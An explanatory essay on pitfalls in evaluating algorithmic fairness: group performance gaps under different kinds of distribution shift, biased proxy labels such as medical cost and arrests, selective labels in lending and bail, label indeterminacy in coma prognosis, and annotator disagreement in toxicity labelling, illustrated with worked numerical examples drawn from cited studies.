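Even a real gap between groups does not show that a model without one was possible. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers an ideal model that gives each person's true probability of the outcome, given the input features. The paper shows that this model's performance will generally still differ between groups, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict. Which comparisons still show equal performance depends on how the groups differ.

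Under covariate shift, some features are more common in one group than another, but people with the same features have the same risk. Suppose a model sees only whether a patient's cough is mild or severe. At each of two clinics, 10% of patients with a mild cough and 60% of those with a severe cough have pneumonia. The most accurate rule is to flag severe coughs, which is right for 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones. If 80% of patients at the first clinic and 20% at the second have a mild cough, the rule is 84% accurate at the first and 66% accurate at the second. The true positive rates differ too, at 60% and 96%. But patients with the same cough get equally accurate predictions at both clinics.

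Under label shift, the base rates differ, but ill people have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do healthy people. The hospital model in the previous section fits this description if it flags anyone with a positive blood test and the test works equally well at any age. Its true positive and false positive rates were the same for older and younger patients, but they may not stay the same if the model also uses age. A positive test means an 89% risk for an older patient and only a 47% risk for a younger one. A model that uses age will therefore estimate risk better, but if it flags everyone above 50%, it will detect 80% of cases in older patients and none in younger ones.

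Under outcome shift, the features are equally common in both groups, but the same features imply different risks. Suppose half the people in each of two equally large towns have a cough. Of the people with a cough, 80% are ill in the first town, because of a factory that isn't recorded in the data, and 60% are ill in the second. Of the people without a cough, 10% are ill in both towns. A model that doesn't have the town as an input will give everyone with a cough a 70% risk, which is too low in the first town and too high in the second. Adding the town as an input corrects the estimates, but if the model flags everyone above 50%, its accuracy is 85% in the first town and 75% in the second with or without that input.

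The comparisons that stay equal, according to Pfohl and colleagues, are these:

| | Any model that doesn't know the group | The best model that knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | People with the same features | People with the same features, or the same score |
| Label shift | People with the same label | People with the same score |
| Outcome shift | None of these | People with the same score |

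Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once, and the last row then applies.

### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted evaluation to the usual breakdown by group. It compares a group's performance with that of the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group in some chosen respect. If the two clinics in the example are equally large, overall accuracy is 75%, nine points above the second clinic's 66%. Each patient is then weighted by the probability that someone with the same cough attends the second clinic, which is 0.2 for a mild cough and 0.8 for a severe one. The weighted accuracy of the whole population is also 66%, so the difference in cough severity explains the whole gap.

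In the towns example, coughs are equally common in both towns, so reweighting by cough changes nothing. Overall accuracy stays at 80%, and the second town stays five points below it. The evaluator can conclude that the towns differ in something other than the recorded features.

A gap that reweighting explains may still reflect a fault in the model. A useless model that flags nobody would be 80% accurate at the first clinic and 50% accurate at the second, and reweighting by cough would also explain that gap completely. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method cannot separate a poor model's avoidable errors from those that even the best model would make. The method also attributes too much of the gap to the features when they nearly reveal the group, because then hardly anyone outside the group has similar features to compare.

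### When selection defeats the tests

All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model will be used on. Pfohl and colleagues also simulated data in which people's chance of being recorded depended on both their group and their outcome. The data included 50% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases from the first group, and 25% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases from the second.

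Suppose that, among people whose true risk is 50%, only 38% of those who enter the data are positive in the first group and 24% in the second. The best model trained on these data will give them those scores. It will pass every check on test data collected in the same way, because the scores match the rates in those data. In use, it will underestimate the risk for both groups, and more so for the second.

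No statistical test on the recorded data can detect this. A population in which the true risks are 38% and 24%, and everyone has the same chance of being recorded, would produce the same records. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs outside information, such as how many ill people never saw a doctor. Other kinds of selection do less damage. If the chance of being recorded depends only on a person's features and group, and the model sees both, its scores remain correct. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in every group. (Labels that are less accurate for one group than another raise a similar problem.)

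### Two tests on census data

Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on Californian census records, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task, with about 950,000 people, was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The other task, with about 730,000 people on low incomes, was to predict who had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

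The income task looked more like covariate shift. Giving the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions only slightly, and the recorded features explained more of the gaps between groups. In the insurance task, the same information improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features generally did not explain the gaps. An evaluator who saw only the unweighted gaps would have missed this difference. Nobody knows the true causes behind the census data, so these experiments illustrate the method but can't confirm its explanations. The simulations, where the researchers knew how they had generated the data, mostly matched the theory.

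### What to conclude from a gap, or from equality

If a gap is too large to be chance and the data are representative, one group gets more errors of the measured kind, whatever the cause. That may be reason enough not to use the model. But a gap does not show that the model treats similar people differently or that a better model is available. To judge either claim, an evaluator has to know how the groups' features and base rates differ, how people came to be in the data, and whether the labels are equally reliable for each group.

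Whether a gap is unavoidable also depends on which features the model uses, and a clinic may be able to collect more. The rule that flags severe coughs is the best possible one only for a model whose only input is coughs. If the second clinic also took X-rays, a model might do much better there.

Equal scores show that the groups have the same rate of measured errors, and little else. Reversing a random quarter or so of the model's answers at the first clinic would lower its accuracy there to 66%, the same as at the second, without helping anyone. Equal accuracy can also hide opposite faults, such as missed disease in one group and false alarms in the other. To learn whether a model serves a group well, an evaluator has to compare its results with those of the best model anyone can build for that group, as well as with its own results for other groups.

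### Small groups

Small groups give unreliable scores. Suppose a model gets 34 of a group's 40 cases right, or 85%, and is 92% accurate for everyone else. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For *n* cases with an observed accuracy *p*, the Wilson interval, which Pfohl and colleagues used for some of their estimates, runs from

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

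With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 40, this gives an interval of 71% to 93%. The group's true accuracy could be 20 points below everyone else's, or slightly above it. Narrowing the interval to about two points either way would take roughly 1,200 cases.

The problem is worse for the true positive rate, which depends only on the positive cases. If the base rate is 10%, a group of 40 has about four. A model that identifies three of the four has a measured rate of 75%, with a confidence interval from 30% to 95%. Finding no significant gap between a group this small and another group is very weak evidence that their true positive rates are equal.

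When an evaluator checks many small groups, some may score badly by chance. If a model is truly 90% accurate for each of 20 groups of 40 people, the chance that a particular group scores 80% or less is about 4%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 57%. Reporting only the worst group's score will therefore often suggest a gap in accuracy where none exists.

### Combining many gaps into one number

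The number of groups grows quickly when evaluators combine traits, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with sex and skin type. Two sexes and five racial categories make 10 groups, with 45 gaps between pairs. People choosing between models often want a single number, and they usually take the largest gap. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) call a rule that combines the gaps a meta-metric and argue that it needs as much justification as the metric itself.

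They drew up four patterns of unfairness with the same lowest rate, 0.1, and the same highest, 0.9. The largest gap is 0.8 in every pattern, so that rule cannot distinguish them. Here are three invented patterns of the same kind, showing the true positive rates of four groups:

| | Average gap between pairs | Pairs more than 0.25 apart | Pairs more than 0.6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group left out: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
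| Two blocks: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gradual: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.43 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The gradual pattern is the fairest of the three if only gaps above 0.6 matter, and the least fair if all gaps above 0.25 matter. The average gap makes the pattern that abandons one group entirely look fairest.

The choice of rule also changed which model ranked as fairest on real data. Monnier and colleagues trained seven ordinary classifiers on Adult, a standard dataset, and compared their true positive rates across 10 groups defined by sex and race. Each classifier was the fairest under at least one rule. One ranked first when judged by its largest gap and last under every rule that counted the gaps above a threshold. They gave no confidence intervals for these rankings, so some of the models may not really differ, but the rules produced different rankings from the same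 measured rates.

The rules also tend to disagree more when there are more groups. For 1,000 random sets of rates, rank correlations between rules ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

Weighting the gaps by group size makes the combined number less noisy, but a small group can then fare badly without changing the result much. Weighting small groups more heavily makes the number noisier. Monnier and colleagues suggest choosing a rule by the harm at stake. They would count only large gaps if the concern is that one group might face a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, and add up all the gaps if the concern is widespread income inequality. If the evaluator publishes each group's rate and interval beside the combined number, readers who care about a different harm can apply their own rule.

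## Labels that record something other than the thing of interest

Comparing groups cannot reveal a bias that the labels share with the model. Evaluators often have no record of the thing they care about, so they use a proxy label, a recorded substitute such as a hospital's diagnoses for disease or a court's arrest records for crime. If the proxy is consistently wrong in one direction, the evaluation will favor a model with the same bias and count another model's correct predictions as errors.

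### Missed diagnoses

Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 have a disease, and a model flags 80% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy ones. The evaluator can check the model only against medical records. The records miss 40% of the ill people, both among those the model flags and among those it doesn't, so they list 120 people as ill and 880 as healthy.

| | Measured against the truth | Measured against the records |
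|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 96 |
| Ill and not flagged | 40 | 24 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 144 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 720 | 736 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 16.4% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 40% |

Of the 144 apparent false alarms, 64 are ill people whom the model found and the doctors didn't. The true positive rate comes out right only because the records miss the same share of flagged and unflagged patients. (An evaluator who knows how often the records are wrong can correct the other rates.)

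A second model that copied the records would score 100% on every metric, although it finds only 120 of the 200 ill people. It makes fewer mistakes than the first model (80 against 120), but all 80 are missed patients. If missing a disease is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the first model does less harm. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) calls the usual practice the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is 100% accurate if and only if it reproduces every label.

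Disaggregated evaluation can make the problem worse. For example, the same people could form two groups of 500, each with 100 ill people, and the records could miss 20% of the ill people in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because people in group B see doctors less often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First model: actual true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| First model: measured false positive rate | 13.3% | 19.1% |
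| First model: measured precision | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Copying model: actual true positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| Copying model: measured score on any metric | 100% | 100% |

The first model works equally well for both groups, but it appears to raise more false alarms in group B. The copying model finds half as many of the ill people in group B as in group A, yet it scores perfectly on the test for both groups.

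Training on the records brings a model's predictions closer to them, though no real model copies them exactly. As with the skewed samples in the previous section, a model that can tell the groups apart will underestimate the risk more in group B, yet look well calibrated when checked against the same records.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The founding case is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

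The program's label was a patient's total medical cost in the following year. By that label the program was fair, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. The program did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with other measures of health. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results than white patients with the same score. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill they were.

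Cost was a defensible choice, since the extra care was partly meant to save money and sicker people cost more on average. It was also the industry standard. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not have revealed the problem.

To estimate how many patients the bias affected, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

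No retrained model produced that 46.5%. The swap relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with three different labels, the change was smaller but still large:

| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
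|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of cost less accurate. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Changing only the label, to one that combined health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

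The new label, a count of chronic illnesses, is also a proxy. An illness is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates the gap. Laboratory results partly protect against this because they measure the body directly, but they exist only for people who have had the test. The hospital also wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the sickest.

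### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

ProPublica's COMPAS data recorded arrests, so some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. The recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Those could be the true rates of reoffending, if the police arrested everyone who reoffended. But the recorded rates would be the same if, hypothetically, 60% of each group reoffended and the police arrested 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. Arrest records alone are not enough to rule out the second case.

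Arrest records can reflect where police are concentrated as well as who breaks the law. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research in Seattle by Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, who found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

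Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main result is that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is a proxy. Suppose the police catch one offence in five in a heavily policed district and one in ten in a lightly policed one. One person from each district had two arrests last year. The first probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of 10 offences a year. Next year the first person would commit about 10 offences and have about 2 arrests, while the second would commit about 15 and have about 1.5.

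A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. Anyone who reads its output as a risk of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only past arrests will rate them as equal, which is also wrong but less so.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *Z* one feature and *X* all the other features. Suppose that among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y*′ and negatively correlated with *Y*, or the reverse. Then a model trained on *Y*′ has a smaller average squared error on *Y* if it leaves *Z* out, provided that the predictions of the model with *Z* are linear in *Z*. Including *Z* makes the predictions differ among people with the same *X*, and the higher predictions tend to go to people with lower *Y*. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random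 noise, extra features help, as is usually assumed.

Researchers can compute the correlation between district and arrests, but they have to assume the correlation between district and crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from one American county and simulated future crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the arrest location improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

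They also reanalysed a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which lacked past costs and demographic details. Then they counted the patients selected by each model who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients whatever the size of the programme, and selected more Black patients. A hospital with good health records would do better to train on illness directly. But a hospital that can measure true need only for a small sample can use that sample to decide which predictors to drop.

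### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

In the selective labels problem, the label measures the right quantity, but people's earlier decisions determine which cases have one. A bank must grant a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it, and a judge must grant bail for the court to learn whether the defendant would return for trial.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a difference between two probabilities. Let *X* be what the bank has on file about an applicant, let *Y* = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan, and let *D* = 1 if the bank grants one. The bank wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance that such an applicant would default. Its data contain only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of default among such applicants whom a loan officer also thought worth lending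 to. The two are related by

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*D* = 1 | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1) + P(*D* = 0 | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0).

The bank can estimate everything on the right except the last factor, the default rate among applicants it turned away. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files, and the bank lends to 600 of them, of whom 60 default. The true default rate is 6% if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 46% if none would have. More data will not narrow that range, because the number of rejections grows with the number of applicants.

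So the bank has to assume something about the applicants it rejected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two practices among lenders. In the "known good-bad" approach, the lender tests the model only on loans it granted. In "reject inference", it fills in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the loans it granted or giving some of them more weight. Coston and colleagues themselves assume that among applicants with the same file, those the bank rejected would have defaulted as often as those it accepted, which gives 10% in the example. That is reasonable if officers decide from the file alone, but not if they also use things they notice in the interview and don't write down.

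Even the direction of the error depends on how the evaluator treats the missing cases. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 20 of whom carry contraband. The police search everyone in the first group and find all 20 carriers. In the second group they search only the 20 most suspicious people and find 10 carriers. If the evaluator drops everyone the police did not search, the measured rates are 20% and 50%, and the second group looks worse. If the evaluator counts those people as innocent, the rates are 20% and 10%, and the first group looks worse. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) uses police searches to show that a model trained on selective labels can reverse the bias of the people who made the decisions.

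Standard corrections give extra weight to the kinds of case that are seldom labelled, so they can't work for kinds that are never labelled. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the court has no record of how they would have behaved if released.

They propose using the experts' judgement as the label where the experts agree. They tested this on calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether a child went into care within two years, which was known only if a call worker had passed the case on for investigation. If a case had less than a 5% chance of being passed on, they labelled it as safe. This made no difference to overall performance on the real data, which contained few such cases, but it helped a great deal on partly artificial data that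 contained many. But they built the artificial data on the assumption that the call workers were right. If the call workers all shared a misconception, the method would copy it into the labels, and a model with the same misconception would pass the test.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Selective labels affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose data could show what would happen if a model was stricter than the loan officers, but not if it was more generous. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, the officers approve 600, of whom 60 default. A model would also approve 600, including 500 of the people the officers approved, and 25 of those 500 default. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, so the model's default rate could be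 anywhere from 4.2% to 20.8%. The officers' rate is 10%, so either could have the lower rate.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge in a court releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return for trial. The model picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The court knows whether each of the remaining 70 returned, because the lenient judge released them all. If 8 of them failed to return, the model's choices lead to 8 failures per 100 defendants, compared with the stricter judge's 12, at the same release rate.

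The comparison is valid only if both judges see similar defendants, so the method requires random assignment of cases. The method can't test a release rate above 90%, because no judge releases more than that. It also treats the lenient judge's 10 detained defendants as detained, so it is less informative about a model that would have released them and detained others. The result also depends on one judge's cases, which may be few.

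A randomised trial gives a firmer answer to a narrower question. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials in which some officers see a model's advice and others don't, but a person always decides. Say that each group of officers handles 1,000 applicants, assigned at random:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 600 | 540 | 60 | *R* − 540 |
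| Officers with the model's advice | 700 | 610 | 90 | *R* − 610 |

*R* is the number of applicants in each 1,000 who would repay a loan. It is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when one row is subtracted from the other. The advice led to 30 more defaults and 70 fewer wrongly rejected applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a default harms the lender and a wrongful rejection harms the applicant.

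The result assumes that a loan turns out the same way whoever or whatever approved it, and that one applicant's loan does not affect another's. It doesn't extend to a model acting alone, which might approve people whom both groups of officers would reject. There, data from both groups can narrow the range of possible answers, and D'Amour notes that they narrow it more than a comparison with the most lenient group alone does.

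### When treatment decides the outcome

In medicine, decisions can change outcomes as well as hide them. Tal describes a 1990s project in which Rich Caruana and others trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. One model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The records were accurate, but they reflected the treatment these patients had received. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have stopped giving these patients that care. The doctors needed to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, which no hospital's records contain.

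This problem is most difficult when treatment stops. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma on life support, and doctors and families have to judge whether they might recover. If they withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the judgement was correct. A model trained with these deaths labelled as failures to recover will largely learn to predict decisions to withdraw life support.

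Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients from one American hospital. The outcome was known for only 1,068, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. Among the other 1,429 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could tell whether their brains would recover. Three to five experts had read a case summary for each of the 1,429 and estimated the chance of recovery if life support had continued.

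The researchers tested each model on patients with known outcomes using the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score, which is lower for better predictions. For the other patients, they measured the average distance between the model's probability and the experts' average estimate. They then trained versions of one neural network, varying the weight given to the experts' estimates and to patients known to have done badly.

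| | ROC area, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate extra weights | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong extra weights | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The area under the ROC curve is almost the same for all three models because it depends only on how they rank patients. But for patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points and were mostly higher. This matters because doctors may discuss ending treatment when the chance of recovery falls to about 1%.

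The third model, which is strongly weighted, agrees closely with the experts, but its Brier score is poor. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, a model that gave each of them a 68% chance of recovery would score 0.218. The third model scores much worse because it gives low chances even to patients who recovered.

Agreement with the experts is also not good evidence of accuracy. Shen and colleagues also trained three other types of model on labels that counted every unknown case as a patient with no chance of recovery. For all three types, these models came closer to the experts' estimates than models trained on the experts' own averages (for one type, the average distance was 0.140 against 0.164). Most of the experts' estimates were very low, so pessimistic models score well on this measure, even when they are pessimistic about patients who had a real chance.

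The experts may themselves be too pessimistic. Doctors withdraw life support from patients who seem hopeless, those patients die, and the deaths appear to confirm the prognosis. An expert who has worked in hospitals where this happens has probably seen few similar patients whose treatment continued. For 686 of the 1,429 patients, the experts also disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was above 1%. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe and report the two sets of results separately. That seems right, because readers couldn't tell how much of a single combined score depended on guesses that nobody can check.

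## Who does the labelling and how disagreement is settled

The experts in the coma study were estimating something that would have had a definite answer if treatment had continued, but many labels have no such answer. Whether a comment is toxic depends on how people take it, which varies from person to person. An evaluator who wants one label per comment has to decide whom to ask, how to put the question, and what to do when answers conflict. Each decision can change the ground truth, and therefore every model's score.

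### Beliefs and identity

In the best-known study of annotators' beliefs, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swear words. The participants also filled in questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

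The higher people scored for racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. People with higher scores also found the posts in African American English slightly more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Squaring these correlations shows that the belief score accounts for about a third of the variation between people in the first case and less than 1% in the second. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ detectably.

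In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Their tendency to rate posts in African American English as more offensive fell just short of statistical significance, but conservative annotators rated those posts as more offensive and more racist.

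Sap and colleagues then audited Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people above the average for racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people below it. If the detector matched both groups equally well, a difference this large would still turn up about 6% of the time. The correlations show only which group's ordering of the posts the scores match more closely, so they can't show that the detector scored racist posts too low. The researchers called the audit a pilot, and it is best read as a reason to check other detectors.

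For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group a post was about (insiders) and half from other people (outsiders). Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. An evaluator therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making them all a little stricter or more lenient.

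Some of the 27.5% reflects which annotators happened to be chosen, because each side had only three per post. If 70% of insiders and 70% of outsiders would call a post toxic, a panel of three from each group would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. Insiders' and outsiders' ratings did differ by more than chance would explain, but the 27.5% combines that difference with the effect of chance.

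### What a majority vote does

Most evaluators settle disagreement by majority vote. Suppose 20% of annotators each have a 0.9 probability of calling a certain comment toxic, perhaps because they recognise a coded insult, and the other 80% each have a 0.2 probability. An annotator picked at random will call it toxic with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The chance that at least three out of five do so is

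10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22.

So the comment gets the label "toxic" only about 22% of the time, even though one reader in five almost always finds it toxic. The result depends heavily on who sits on the panel:

| Panel of five annotators | Chance that the majority says "toxic" |
|---|---|
| All from the 20% | 99% |
| Picked at random | 22% |
| One from the 20%, four from the rest | 17% |
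| All from the rest | 6% |

A classifier that flags 100 comments like this one would be judged right about 99, 22 or 6 times, depending on the panel. Hiring more annotators makes the minority's view less likely to prevail. With 25 picked at random, the chance of a toxic label falls to about 5%. Reserving one place in five for the minority also makes a toxic label less likely than random selection does, because random panels sometimes include two or three minority annotators.

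The majority label, "harmless", is correct if the evaluator wants to know what most readers think, and a bigger panel finds it more reliably. The vote is less useful for deciding whether the comment insults the people it is about, because most of the voters are in a poor position to know.

The effect appears in the real toxicity ratings used in *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending difficult moderation cases to a panel. Five annotators rated each comment. Of the individual ratings, 29% were "toxic", but only 21% of the comments had a majority of "toxic" ratings.

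### Agreement coefficients

Evaluators often defend their labels by reporting how well the annotators agreed. The raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret, since two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading anything. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. With yes-or-no labels, both are the share of pairs of labels that differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa apply the same idea with slightly different definitions of chance.

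Suppose two annotators label two batches of 1,000 comments each and disagree on 50 comments in each batch, so raw agreement is 95% both times. In the first batch they agree that 475 are toxic and 475 are harmless, so half of all labels are "toxic", *D*ₑ is 0.5 and alpha is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.90. In the second they agree that 10 are toxic and 940 are harmless, so only 3.5% of the labels are "toxic", *D*ₑ is about 0.068 and alpha is 0.26. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox. The low alpha is informative, because the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 60 comments that either of them thought toxic, but coefficients from collections with different base rates are not directly comparable.

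Agreement about toxicity is usually low. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier results, including alphas of 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia's talk pages and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech. In Suvarna and colleagues' collection, alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

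A high alpha does not prove that the labels are correct, because the formula compares annotators only with one another. Annotators who all mistake friendly swearing for abuse agree perfectly about it. An evaluator can also raise alpha by recruiting people who share the same beliefs. Alpha also does not show who disagrees with whom. If half the annotators call a comment toxic, the comment adds the same amount of disagreement whether they split at random or all the women chose one label and all the men the other.

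### How much groups explain

If disagreement followed group lines, an evaluator could recruit a few people from each group and report their results separately. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried to separate polarisation that groups explain from polarisation they don't. They measure polarisation from the shape of a comment's ratings. If 20 people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and ten choose 1, four choose 2 and six choose 5, the ratings have a main peak at 1 and a second peak at 5. The second peak stands six ratings above its neighbour and the main peak is ten ratings high, so polarisation is 6/10, or 0.6. Ratings with a single peak score 0.

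For each comment, they looked for any set of three or more annotators whose ratings were not polarised. In two collections with five or six annotators per comment, some comments had no such set, so no grouping of those annotators by any trait, known or unknown, could explain the polarisation. In two collections with 70 or more annotators per comment, they always found one. This difference may reflect little more than the number of annotators, because it is easy to find three people who agree among 100, whether or not they have anything else in common.

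In a more useful test, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared the polarisation within each actual group of annotators with that in random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Race had a detectable effect in three of the four collections, and being a man or a woman had one in two. All but one of the significant effects were smaller than 0.3, and the exception, 0.53 for transgender annotators, is based on a sample of 31. The direction of the effects is hard to interpret because the paper's formula and its explanation give opposite meanings to a positive score. They also found that estimates improve little beyond about 20 annotators per comment, which is far more than most collections have.

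Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four collections of harmful-language ratings with models that allow for some annotators being stricter than others. In two of the collections, traits such as gender, race and age had an effect only in combination with other factors. In one collection, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and in another, age made more difference among people with strong political views. In a third, the researchers split the annotators at random into two halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. A new panel with similar demographics to the old one may therefore rate differently.

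The method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out modest effects of race or gender. In the fourth collection, the most dependable predictors were whether annotators thought a comment should be removed and whether they were happy to see it. These predictors explain little, since both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic.

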